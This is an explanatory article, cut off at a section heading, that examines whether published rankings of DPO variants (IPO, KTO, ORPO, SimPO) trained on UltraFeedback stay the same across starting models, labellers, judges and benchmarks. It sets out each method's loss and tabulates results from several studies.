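# Do rankings of DPO variants hold on preference datasets other than UltraFeedback?

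## What are the DPO variants, and what would it mean for their ranking to hold?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Within about a year, other groups had published variants, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, and reported that they matched or beat the original. Most of these comparisons use a few chat benchmarks and one training dataset, UltraFeedback, which was labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer with other data, such as human ratings or medical questions, needs to know whether the methods would rank in the same order on that data.

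### From preference pairs to DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). Training on such pairs is usually the last stage of making a chat model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to reproduce example responses.

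Unlike SFT, preference training includes a way to make bad responses less likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

The older way of doing so goes through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

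$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then uses those scores to train the language model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, scaled by a setting called beta ($\beta$), grows as the model drifts from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably. The procedure works, but it requires running several networks at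 once and generating text throughout training.

DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels, and a loss remains that contains no reward model at all:

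$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\Delta(y)$, the log-ratio of a response, is its log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. DPO is designed to widen the gap between the two. Beta scales this gap, the sigmoid $\sigma$ converts it into a probability that the chosen response wins, and the negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss.

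At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 10 brings the loss to 0.31 and a gap of 50 to 0.007. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it, but by less as the gap grows. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

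DPO is a pairwise loss, meaning it depends only on the gap between the two responses. The loss is the same whether the chosen response gains 10 and the rejected one doesn't change, or the chosen one loses 10 and the rejected one loses 20. DPO also trains offline, on responses from a fixed dataset, whereas PPO keeps sampling new ones from the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, concludes that DPO therefore depends on the quality and coverage of its preference data and may inherit that data's biases. The four variants share this dependence, though their losses use the data differently.

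### Four variants and the faults they were meant to repair

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) targets overfitting. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a case in which one response always beats another. Under Bradley–Terry a win rate of 100% requires an infinite gap in reward, and the best model then gives the loser a probability of zero, however heavy the penalty for leaving the reference model. True preferences are seldom that lopsided, but small samples make them look so. If 80% of people would favour a response and the dataset records a single vote, the recorded win rate can only be 0% or 100%. IPO therefore gives the gap between the two log-ratios a finite target:

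$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The setting $\tau$ plays the same role as beta in DPO. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, so gaps of 0 and 10 give the same loss, whereas DPO's loss would be lower at 10. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows a drawback of the fixed target: if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the trained model can reach the target and still favour that response. Azar and colleagues ran their experiments on small artificial choice problems, so their support for IPO on language models was theoretical.

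Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs, which are scarcer and dearer than plain approval or disapproval. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its shape from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each response carries a label, desirable or undesirable, and its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D - \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U - \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

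Here $r$ is the log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ for that one response, $z_0$ is a running estimate of how far the model has drifted from its reference overall, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example. KTO is a pointwise loss, meaning it pushes each response's score up or down separately. To train with it on a preference dataset, researchers split $n$ pairs into $2n$ labelled examples. The curve flattens at both ends, so an example with an extreme score hardly affects training. This protects the model from mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it may also keep the model from learning examples that are correct but hard.

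Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), the method of Hong and colleagues, addresses the cost of DPO's separate SFT stage and its second, frozen model. It folds both jobs into one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log o(y_w) - \log o(y_l)\big), \qquad o(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{1-p_\theta(y|x)}$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second compares the odds $o(y)$ of the two responses and is weighted by $\lambda$, which Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. The quantity $p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that this averaging means ORPO already contains a form of length normalisation.

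Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) repairs a mismatch between training and use. A model that answers a user relies on its own probabilities, with no reference model involved, yet DPO trains a ratio to the reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training on UltraFeedback the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss uses that average directly:

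$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with the reference model set to a constant, plus a margin and length normalisation. An intermediate version, length-normalised DPO, keeps the reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens.

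The losses differ in what they need, a comparison for which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and Meng and colleagues both supply the raw material:

| Method | Reference model | Paired data | SFT term | Length normalisation | Settings in the loss | Extra settings compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | yes | no | no | $\beta$ | – |
| IPO | yes | yes | no | no | $\tau$ | none |
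| KTO | yes | no | no | no | $\beta, \lambda_D, \lambda_U$ | two weights |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes | yes | $\lambda$ | none |
| SimPO | no | yes | no | yes | $\beta, \gamma$ | margin |

These entries describe the published formulas, but code can differ from them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* remarks that practitioners commonly apply length normalisation to DPO-like losses without stating it, so two results labelled "DPO" may come from different losses. The training procedure can also differ from the original design. ORPO can start from a base model, but Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods, and it scored better that way.

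The scale of beta also differs between variants. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, while Ethayarajh and colleagues start from 0.1 for KTO, partly because SimPO averages over tokens, which gives a far smaller number than KTO's sum over the whole response. KTO also works best with a learning rate (the size of each training step) two to ten times that of DPO. A comparison that copies one method's settings to another can therefore end up ranking the settings rather than the methods.

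### UltraFeedback and the chat benchmarks

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to replace slow and costly human labelling with labels from GPT-4. They drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, ranging from everyday conversations with ChatGPT to questions built on false premises. For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from weak early chat models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. This produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 read the four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall score.

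The result is a table of ratings, which must be converted into preference pairs. An early and influential conversion, used to train the chat model Zephyr, used the overall score. Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, then found that some responses with harsh critiques had the maximum overall score of 10, a problem it traced to roughly 2,000 examples. It rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four aspect ratings instead, which changed the chosen response in about half of all cases. Two models "trained on UltraFeedback" may therefore have learned from substantially different preferences.

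UltraFeedback's prompts were also flawed because they include questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a model trained on them has already seen some of the test questions. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a manually cleaned version from Argilla, which leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts and holds 60,908 pairs. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on two labellings of these pairs. The model averaged 60.3 across their evaluations when the labels were based on the overall score and 61.0 when they were based on the aspect ratings. This 0.7-point gap is comparable to many of the differences between algorithms.

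Some experiments keep only UltraFeedback's prompts and replace its responses. In half of their set-ups, Meng and colleagues had the starting model generate five new responses to each prompt, then used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. Pairs whose responses come from the model being trained are called on-policy data. Using them removes one peculiarity of the original dataset, whose responses come from many other models.

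Three chat benchmarks supply most of the published scores:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one of its own, and the result is a win rate.
- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from an older GPT-4, and the result is again a win rate.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo rates each response from 1 to 10, and the result is the average rating.

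Model judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes this correction for response length. The Arena-Hard scores that Meng and colleagues report have no such correction. The judge is also closely related to the labeller, since GPT-4 decides which UltraFeedback responses count as good and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grades the trained model. A method that quickly fits GPT-4's preferences will therefore score well, whether or not it would do equally well with human labels.

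### What counts as a ranking that holds

The cleanest test is to train every method separately on two datasets, with the same starting model, tuning effort and evaluation. The ranking holds if the methods finish in the same order both times. It can fail because methods swap places, the gaps between them become too small to distinguish from noise, or one method's performance collapses.

Rank correlation measures swaps. The common version, Spearman's, compares each method's position in the two orderings:

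$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the number of places by which a method has moved. Suppose that one dataset ranks three methods A, B, C. If a second dataset gives the same order, every $d$ is 0 and $\rho = 1$. If it gives B, A, C, two methods have each moved one place, the squares sum to 2, and $\rho = 0.5$. The order B, C, A gives −0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

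Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, and three of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the original ranking. A random order would reach 0.5 half the time, so that value is no evidence of stability when only three methods are compared. With five methods, a swap between neighbours still leaves $\rho$ at 0.9, and only 5 of the 120 possible orders reach that level. Comparisons of many methods therefore give much better evidence about stability than comparisons of two or three.

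Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If three methods score 20.1, 20.0 and 12.0 on one dataset and 20.0, 20.1 and 12.0 on another, the correlation is only 0.5, although nothing of practical interest has changed. Some real leads are almost this small. Hong and colleagues reported that one of their ORPO models beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2 by 11.33% to 10.99%, with a standard error of nearly one point on each figure. Those standard errors cover only the variation from the choice of benchmark questions, and retraining with a different random seed would add more.

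MT-Bench is especially prone to near-ties. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares ten preference-training methods on four starting models, and their average MT-Bench scores all lie between 8.78 and 9.18. ORPO finishes last of the ten on Llama-3-Instruct, with a score of 8.8, and ties for first on Mistral-Instruct, with 9.1. This large change in rank corresponds to a difference of only 0.3 points on a benchmark of 80 questions. Meng and colleagues also judged that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random.

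In a collapse, by contrast, the model stops producing usable text, or its score on some task falls to a fraction of its former value. When Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO without a prior SFT stage, the resulting models rambled and invented whole conversations. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the output of a Llama-2 model trained with SFT and then DPO, but the same model had already failed after SFT alone, so DPO cannot be the only cause. A collapse puts a method in last place, and a rank correlation counts that the same as any other last place. A smaller learning rate or a better starting model might have prevented the collapse, so both are worth checking before blaming the dataset.

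The dataset can also matter enormously while the ranking stays intact. The score of method $m$ on dataset $d$ splits into parts:

$$s_{m,d} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_{m,d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the method's general advantage, and $b_d$ is the dataset's general effect, which is the same for every method. The interaction, $c_{m,d}$, is what a method gains or loses on that particular dataset. $b_d$ cancels when we compare two methods on the same dataset, so only the interaction can reorder them, and only if it outweighs the difference in their general advantages.

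Both patterns appear in a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with DPO and with PPO on five datasets. They averaged the results over evaluations of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. PPO is not a DPO variant, but the same reasoning applies.

| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, truthfulness | PPO, truthfulness |
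|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

The choice of dataset has a large effect on the overall average, with each algorithm scoring 6.3 points higher on UltraFeedback than on Chatbot Arena. PPO still leads on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the order holds, though only barely on HH-RLHF.

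On truthfulness, however, DPO leads by 2 points or more on four datasets, while PPO leads by 2.2 on UltraFeedback. A researcher who had only UltraFeedback would have concluded that PPO makes models more truthful than DPO does. The reversal could be partly due to chance, since there is only one pair of models per dataset, but a test on UltraFeedback alone cannot reveal this kind of interaction between method and dataset.

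## What ranking does UltraFeedback give, and is it stable even there?

The best-known ranking of DPO variants comes from the comparison Meng and colleagues published alongside SimPO in 2024. Among the five methods followed here, SimPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO second. Every model in that comparison was trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, so the results also show whether the ranking holds when the prompts stay the same but the starting model, judge or test changes. The top two places stay the same across starting models, but not under a newer judge. The order below them depends on the starting model, and on tests of knowledge and mathematics the ranking sometimes nearly reverses.

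### The case for SimPO

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models in two settings each. In the Base settings, they ran SFT on a base model using UltraChat, a set of 200,000 chat examples, and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct settings, they started from a finished chat model, generated on-policy responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, and labeled them with PairRM, a small reward model. The Instruct settings therefore use none of UltraFeedback's responses or GPT-4 ratings.

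These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

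SimPO wins in all four settings, beating DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and four other methods by at least 3.6 points. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1 to 1.4 points for the raw win rates. Judging by these, SimPO's lead over DPO is at least twice the combined sampling error in every setting.

The baselines were also tuned. Meng and colleagues warn that earlier research may have underrated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They searched four learning rates for every method, along with the settings in its loss, and reported the best result. On Llama-3-Base, they even chose the sampling temperature by testing DPO, then used it for all the methods. However, they tried 12 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO and only three values of beta for DPO. Studies that give each method equal tuning address this imbalance.

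Longer answers don't explain the result. SimPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three settings, but on Llama-3-Instruct they were slightly shorter and still won. Meng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model with SimPO and submitted it to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous responses. The original model ranked 36th and the SimPO version 25th, the best place for any model under 10 billion parameters. This confirms that SimPO improved the model, but not that it beats DPO, because they didn't enter a DPO version.

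### Below the top two, the order follows the starting model

The two Base settings offer the cleanest comparison, since they share prompts, responses and labels and differ only in the starting model. On Mistral-Base the order is SimPO, DPO, ORPO, KTO, IPO. On Llama-3-Base it is SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO. ORPO and IPO have each moved two places and the other methods none, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 2^2)}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

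Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 21 agree with the original at least this well, so a random order would agree that well about one time in six. The agreement also comes entirely from the top two methods, since the order of the bottom three has reversed.

Some of this is noise. KTO and IPO, for example, are effectively tied on Llama-3-Base, 0.2 points apart. But the swap between ORPO and IPO looks real, because it also appears in the Instruct settings. ORPO beats IPO on both Mistral models, by 2.9 and 4.2 points, while IPO beats ORPO on both Llama models, by 2.2 and 7.1. In the earlier formula, this is an interaction between method and starting model, and it is large enough to reorder methods even when the dataset stays the same.

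### The other chat benchmarks agree only on SimPO

Arena-Hard gives these win rates for the same models:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.4 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| IPO | 7.5 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| KTO | 5.6 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 26.4 |
| ORPO | 7.0 | 10.8 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 33.8 |

SimPO again ranks first of the five in every setting, though it leads by only 0.2 points on Mistral-Instruct and 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. DPO loses second place in two settings. On Llama-3-Base, IPO passes it by 17.8 to 15.9, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. On Mistral-Instruct, ORPO passes it by 20.8 to 16.3, and the intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, but the ORPO and DPO models' responses were almost equally long in that setting, so length can't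 explain the gap.

Length probably does matter for Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a variant that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. CPO scored 22.6 on Mistral-Instruct, ahead of SimPO, but its responses were about 50% longer, and Meng and colleagues suspect that the extra length raised its score on the benchmark.

The rankings differ most between the two Instruct settings. From Mistral-Instruct to Llama-3-Instruct, ORPO falls from second to last, KTO drops one place, and DPO and IPO each rise by two. The rank correlation is 0.1, close to what unrelated rankings would give. Both settings use the same prompts and labeller, although each model trained on its own responses.

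The five methods' MT-Bench scores are too close to support any ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they differ by at most 0.6 points in any setting, and by only 0.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO is first or tied for first in every setting with this judge, but with GPT-4 as the judge, it ties for last on both Instruct models and IPO comes first. On Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-4 gives the starting model 8.1 before any preference training, higher than the 8.0 it gives DPO, ORPO and SimPO.

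### New labels for the same prompts

Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct setting with the same prompts and starting model, but replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the generated responses.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate, PairRM | Length-controlled win rate, ArmoRM | Raw win rate, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
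| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 27.3 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |

On the length-controlled measure, the only change in order is that ORPO overtakes KTO, and the rank correlation is 0.9. With the new labels, IPO gained 11.2 points, ORPO 9.6, SimPO 9.0 and DPO 7.9, but KTO gained only 1.0. The average gain was 7.7 points, more than the gap between SimPO and DPO under either labeller.

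SimPO's first place now also depends on the measure. DPO ties with it on the raw win rate, and IPO beats it by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good. That is true of DPO, IPO and SimPO on those two measures, but not of the five methods as a group, because the gap between best and worst on the length-controlled win rate grew from 16.2 to 19.6 points.

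SimPO's settings also changed with the labels. Its beta rose to 10 and its margin to 3, both far outside the ranges Meng and colleagues had searched before, so some of its gain may come from the new settings.

The choice of which responses to pair can also favour one method over another. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules for selecting pairs, and trains models on the resulting pairs with DPO, IPO and SimPO. Two of the rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, were among the best with all three methods. Another, DeltaQwen, was good enough for DPO on common domains but did much worse with IPO and SimPO, so comparing the methods on its pairs would favour DPO. Random pairing did relatively better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO when the dataset was large.

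### A different judge

All the chat scores so far come from GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, took the models that Meng and colleagues had released, generated new responses and had the newer GPT-4.1 judge them. Nobody retrained the five methods, so differences in tuning can't explain any change. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Base models were:

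| Method | Mistral-Base, original | Mistral-Base, GPT-4.1 | Llama-3-Base, original | Llama-3-Base, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 4.3 | 22.0 | 6.8 |

SimPO drops from first to last on Mistral-Base and from first to second on Llama-3-Base. The loss of its 6.4-point lead over DPO on Mistral-Base matters more than the new order there, which means little because all five scores lie within 1.2 points of each other and the standard errors are 0.6 to 0.8. On Llama-3-Base, DPO leads SimPO by 2.6 points, about one and a half times the combined standard error, so that reversal is only suggestive.

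There are reasons not to dismiss SimPO on this evidence. It still had the highest raw win rate of the five on Mistral-Base, and on Llama-3-Instruct it beat DPO by 24.7 to 19.5 on the length-controlled measure. The Base models' scores also fell so far that there was little room for differences between them. Pang and colleagues changed the responses as well as the judge, so the fall could come from either. Even so, SimPO's advantage in the Base settings, the only ones that use UltraFeedback's actual pairs, looks much less secure than the original table suggests.

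### Tests with right answers give another order

Meng and colleagues also ran their models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with known answers that covers general knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, followed the same training set-up and used the leaderboard's newer and harder tests, which include competition mathematics and the following of precise instructions. The averages for the Base models are:

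| Method | Mistral-Base, older tests | Llama-3-Base, older tests | Mistral-Base, newer tests | Llama-3-Base, newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.3 | 62.3 | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 59.2 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 33.9 |
| IPO | 59.1 | 59.5 | 26.5 | 34.4 |
| KTO | 63.4 | 63.7 | 28.6 | 34.8 |
| ORPO | 62.8 | 65.3 | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| SimPO | 59.3 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 34.7 |

KTO and ORPO, which trail on chat, have the two highest average scores on the older tests for both models. The rank correlation between these averages and the length-controlled win rates is −0.7 on Llama-3-Base and −0.9 on Llama-3-Instruct. On Llama-3-Instruct, ORPO has the highest average and SimPO the lowest, and swapping two neighbouring methods would make one ranking the exact reverse of the other. The Llama-3-Instruct averages span only 1.7 points, but the gap is much larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems,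 where ORPO scores 64.6 and SimPO 50.7. The starting model scored 68.7.

Liu and colleagues write in their survey that ORPO consistently has the highest average on both Base models, but their figures support this only for Mistral-Base. On Llama-3-Base, ORPO is third of the five, behind KTO and SimPO, and a sixth method, SLiC-HF, has the highest average, 35.1. On Mistral-Base, ORPO's average is 3.0 points above KTO's, but about 2.6 of those points come from IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. ORPO scores 28.4 on it and KTO 12.9.

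ORPO loses its advantage on the Instruct models, ranking last of the five methods on Mistral-Instruct and tying with KTO for last on Llama-3-Instruct. On these tests, none of the five methods makes either model better than it was before preference training.

ORPO's SFT term may help explain why chat and skill tests rank the same models differently. Meng and colleagues suggest that this term preserves the model's mathematical ability. When they tested the idea by adding an SFT term to SimPO, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7 to 41.4. This is good evidence that the term improves mathematics and worsens chat performance. The SFT term can't be the whole explanation, because KTO doesn't have one and still raised Mistral-Base's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 38.5, while DPO lowered it to 21.8.

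The learning rate has a similar effect. The SimPO model that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and its score on a separate version of the GSM8K mathematics test was 57.4, down from the starting model's 78.5. At half that rate, SimPO scored 77.0 in mathematics but 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2, below the 48.2 that DPO reached on the same data. The comparison isn't quite fair to SimPO, since DPO had also lost mathematical ability, but it shows that which method is best on chat can depend on how much other skill a developer is willing to lose. The trade-off isn't universal. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO improved Gemma 2's chat scores without harming mathematics or knowledge.

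The judge is another likely cause. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a Llama-3-8B model's responses to Arena-Hard's questions. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, while having another model rewrite the responses in a sarcastic tone, with the facts kept, lowered it by 96%. They also asked the judge to mark style, correctness, safety and other qualities separately, and the style mark predicted the overall verdict almost perfectly.

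A method that teaches a pleasing manner could therefore raise a model's score on a chat benchmark without making the model more accurate. Chat benchmarks still measure something that people want. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes of Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 to 0.51 with two collections of tests with right answers. Neither kind of score can replace the other, so a claim that one variant beats another on UltraFeedback is incomplete without the name of the benchmark.

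### Starting without SFT

All the models above had been through SFT or a fuller chat training before the preference stage. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested what happens without it. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on a version of UltraFeedback with about 63,000 pairs, the same source as in the Base settings of Meng and colleagues. They used three starting points: the base model after SFT on UltraChat, the raw base model, and Mistral's finished chat model. These are the MT-Bench scores:

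| Method | After SFT | Raw base model | Finished chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 7.08 |

Without SFT, DPO loses 1.8 points and IPO 3.1, while KTO and CPO lose about half a point or less. These differences are far larger than the usual gaps on MT-Bench, and they change the ranking. DPO leads after SFT, but KTO leads on the raw base model, where IPO is last. IPO is first on the finished chat model, though its lead of 0.09 is negligible. DPO's drop fits the rambling that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw when they left out SFT. CPO probably depends less on SFT because its loss already includes an SFT term.

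Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods, but on MT-Bench it leads only on the raw base model. Their math results support the conclusion better. KTO scores highest on GSM8K both with SFT (34.7) and without it (42.2), though CPO is marginally ahead on the finished chat model, 38.5 to 38.3.

After SFT, all four methods reached their best MT-Bench scores when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, a small part of the dataset.

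Every method in this study used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. KTO usually works best with a higher learning rate than DPO, so these results may understate its performance. IPO's score of 3.11 could likewise be due as much to an unsuitable setting as to the missing SFT stage, and we can't separate the two effects from a single run with shared settings.

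## Do the differences survive when every method is tuned equally?

Saeidi and colleagues gave every method the same settings, but a fair comparison has to tune each method separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods this way. On UltraFeedback, most of the gaps between DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO shrank to about the size of the noise, though on the larger models all four beat a group of pointwise methods. On a dataset of summaries, most of the pointwise methods did about as well as those four.

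### One recipe for eight methods

DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO are pairwise losses. The other four methods, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), are pointwise. The first three are related to DPO. ASFT is related to ORPO, and it raises the odds of the chosen response and lowers the odds of the rejected one in two separate terms.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first ran SFT on UltraChat, and every method then trained on UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs from that checkpoint. ORPO and ASFT normally carry out SFT inside their own loss, so the team removed that part and kept only the preference term. They also gave both methods a beta, which neither had before. ORPO's loss becomes

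$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log o(y_w) - \log o(y_l)]\big)$$

and setting $\beta = 1$ gives back the original preference term. When beta is small, the sigmoid stays close to one half, so training keeps pushing on pairs that the model already orders correctly. A larger beta makes those pairs stop mattering sooner.

Each method was tuned over at least six values of beta, usually with three or four learning rates, and its best run was kept. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

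The search was not perfectly equal. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO had seven runs, with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to beta, while ORPO had 24. The team also chose the best runs by their AlpacaEval 2 scores and then reported those same scores. This favors lucky runs, and 24 runs are more likely to include one than seven. Both faults put SimPO at a disadvantage on that model.

### ORPO improves when SFT is a separate stage

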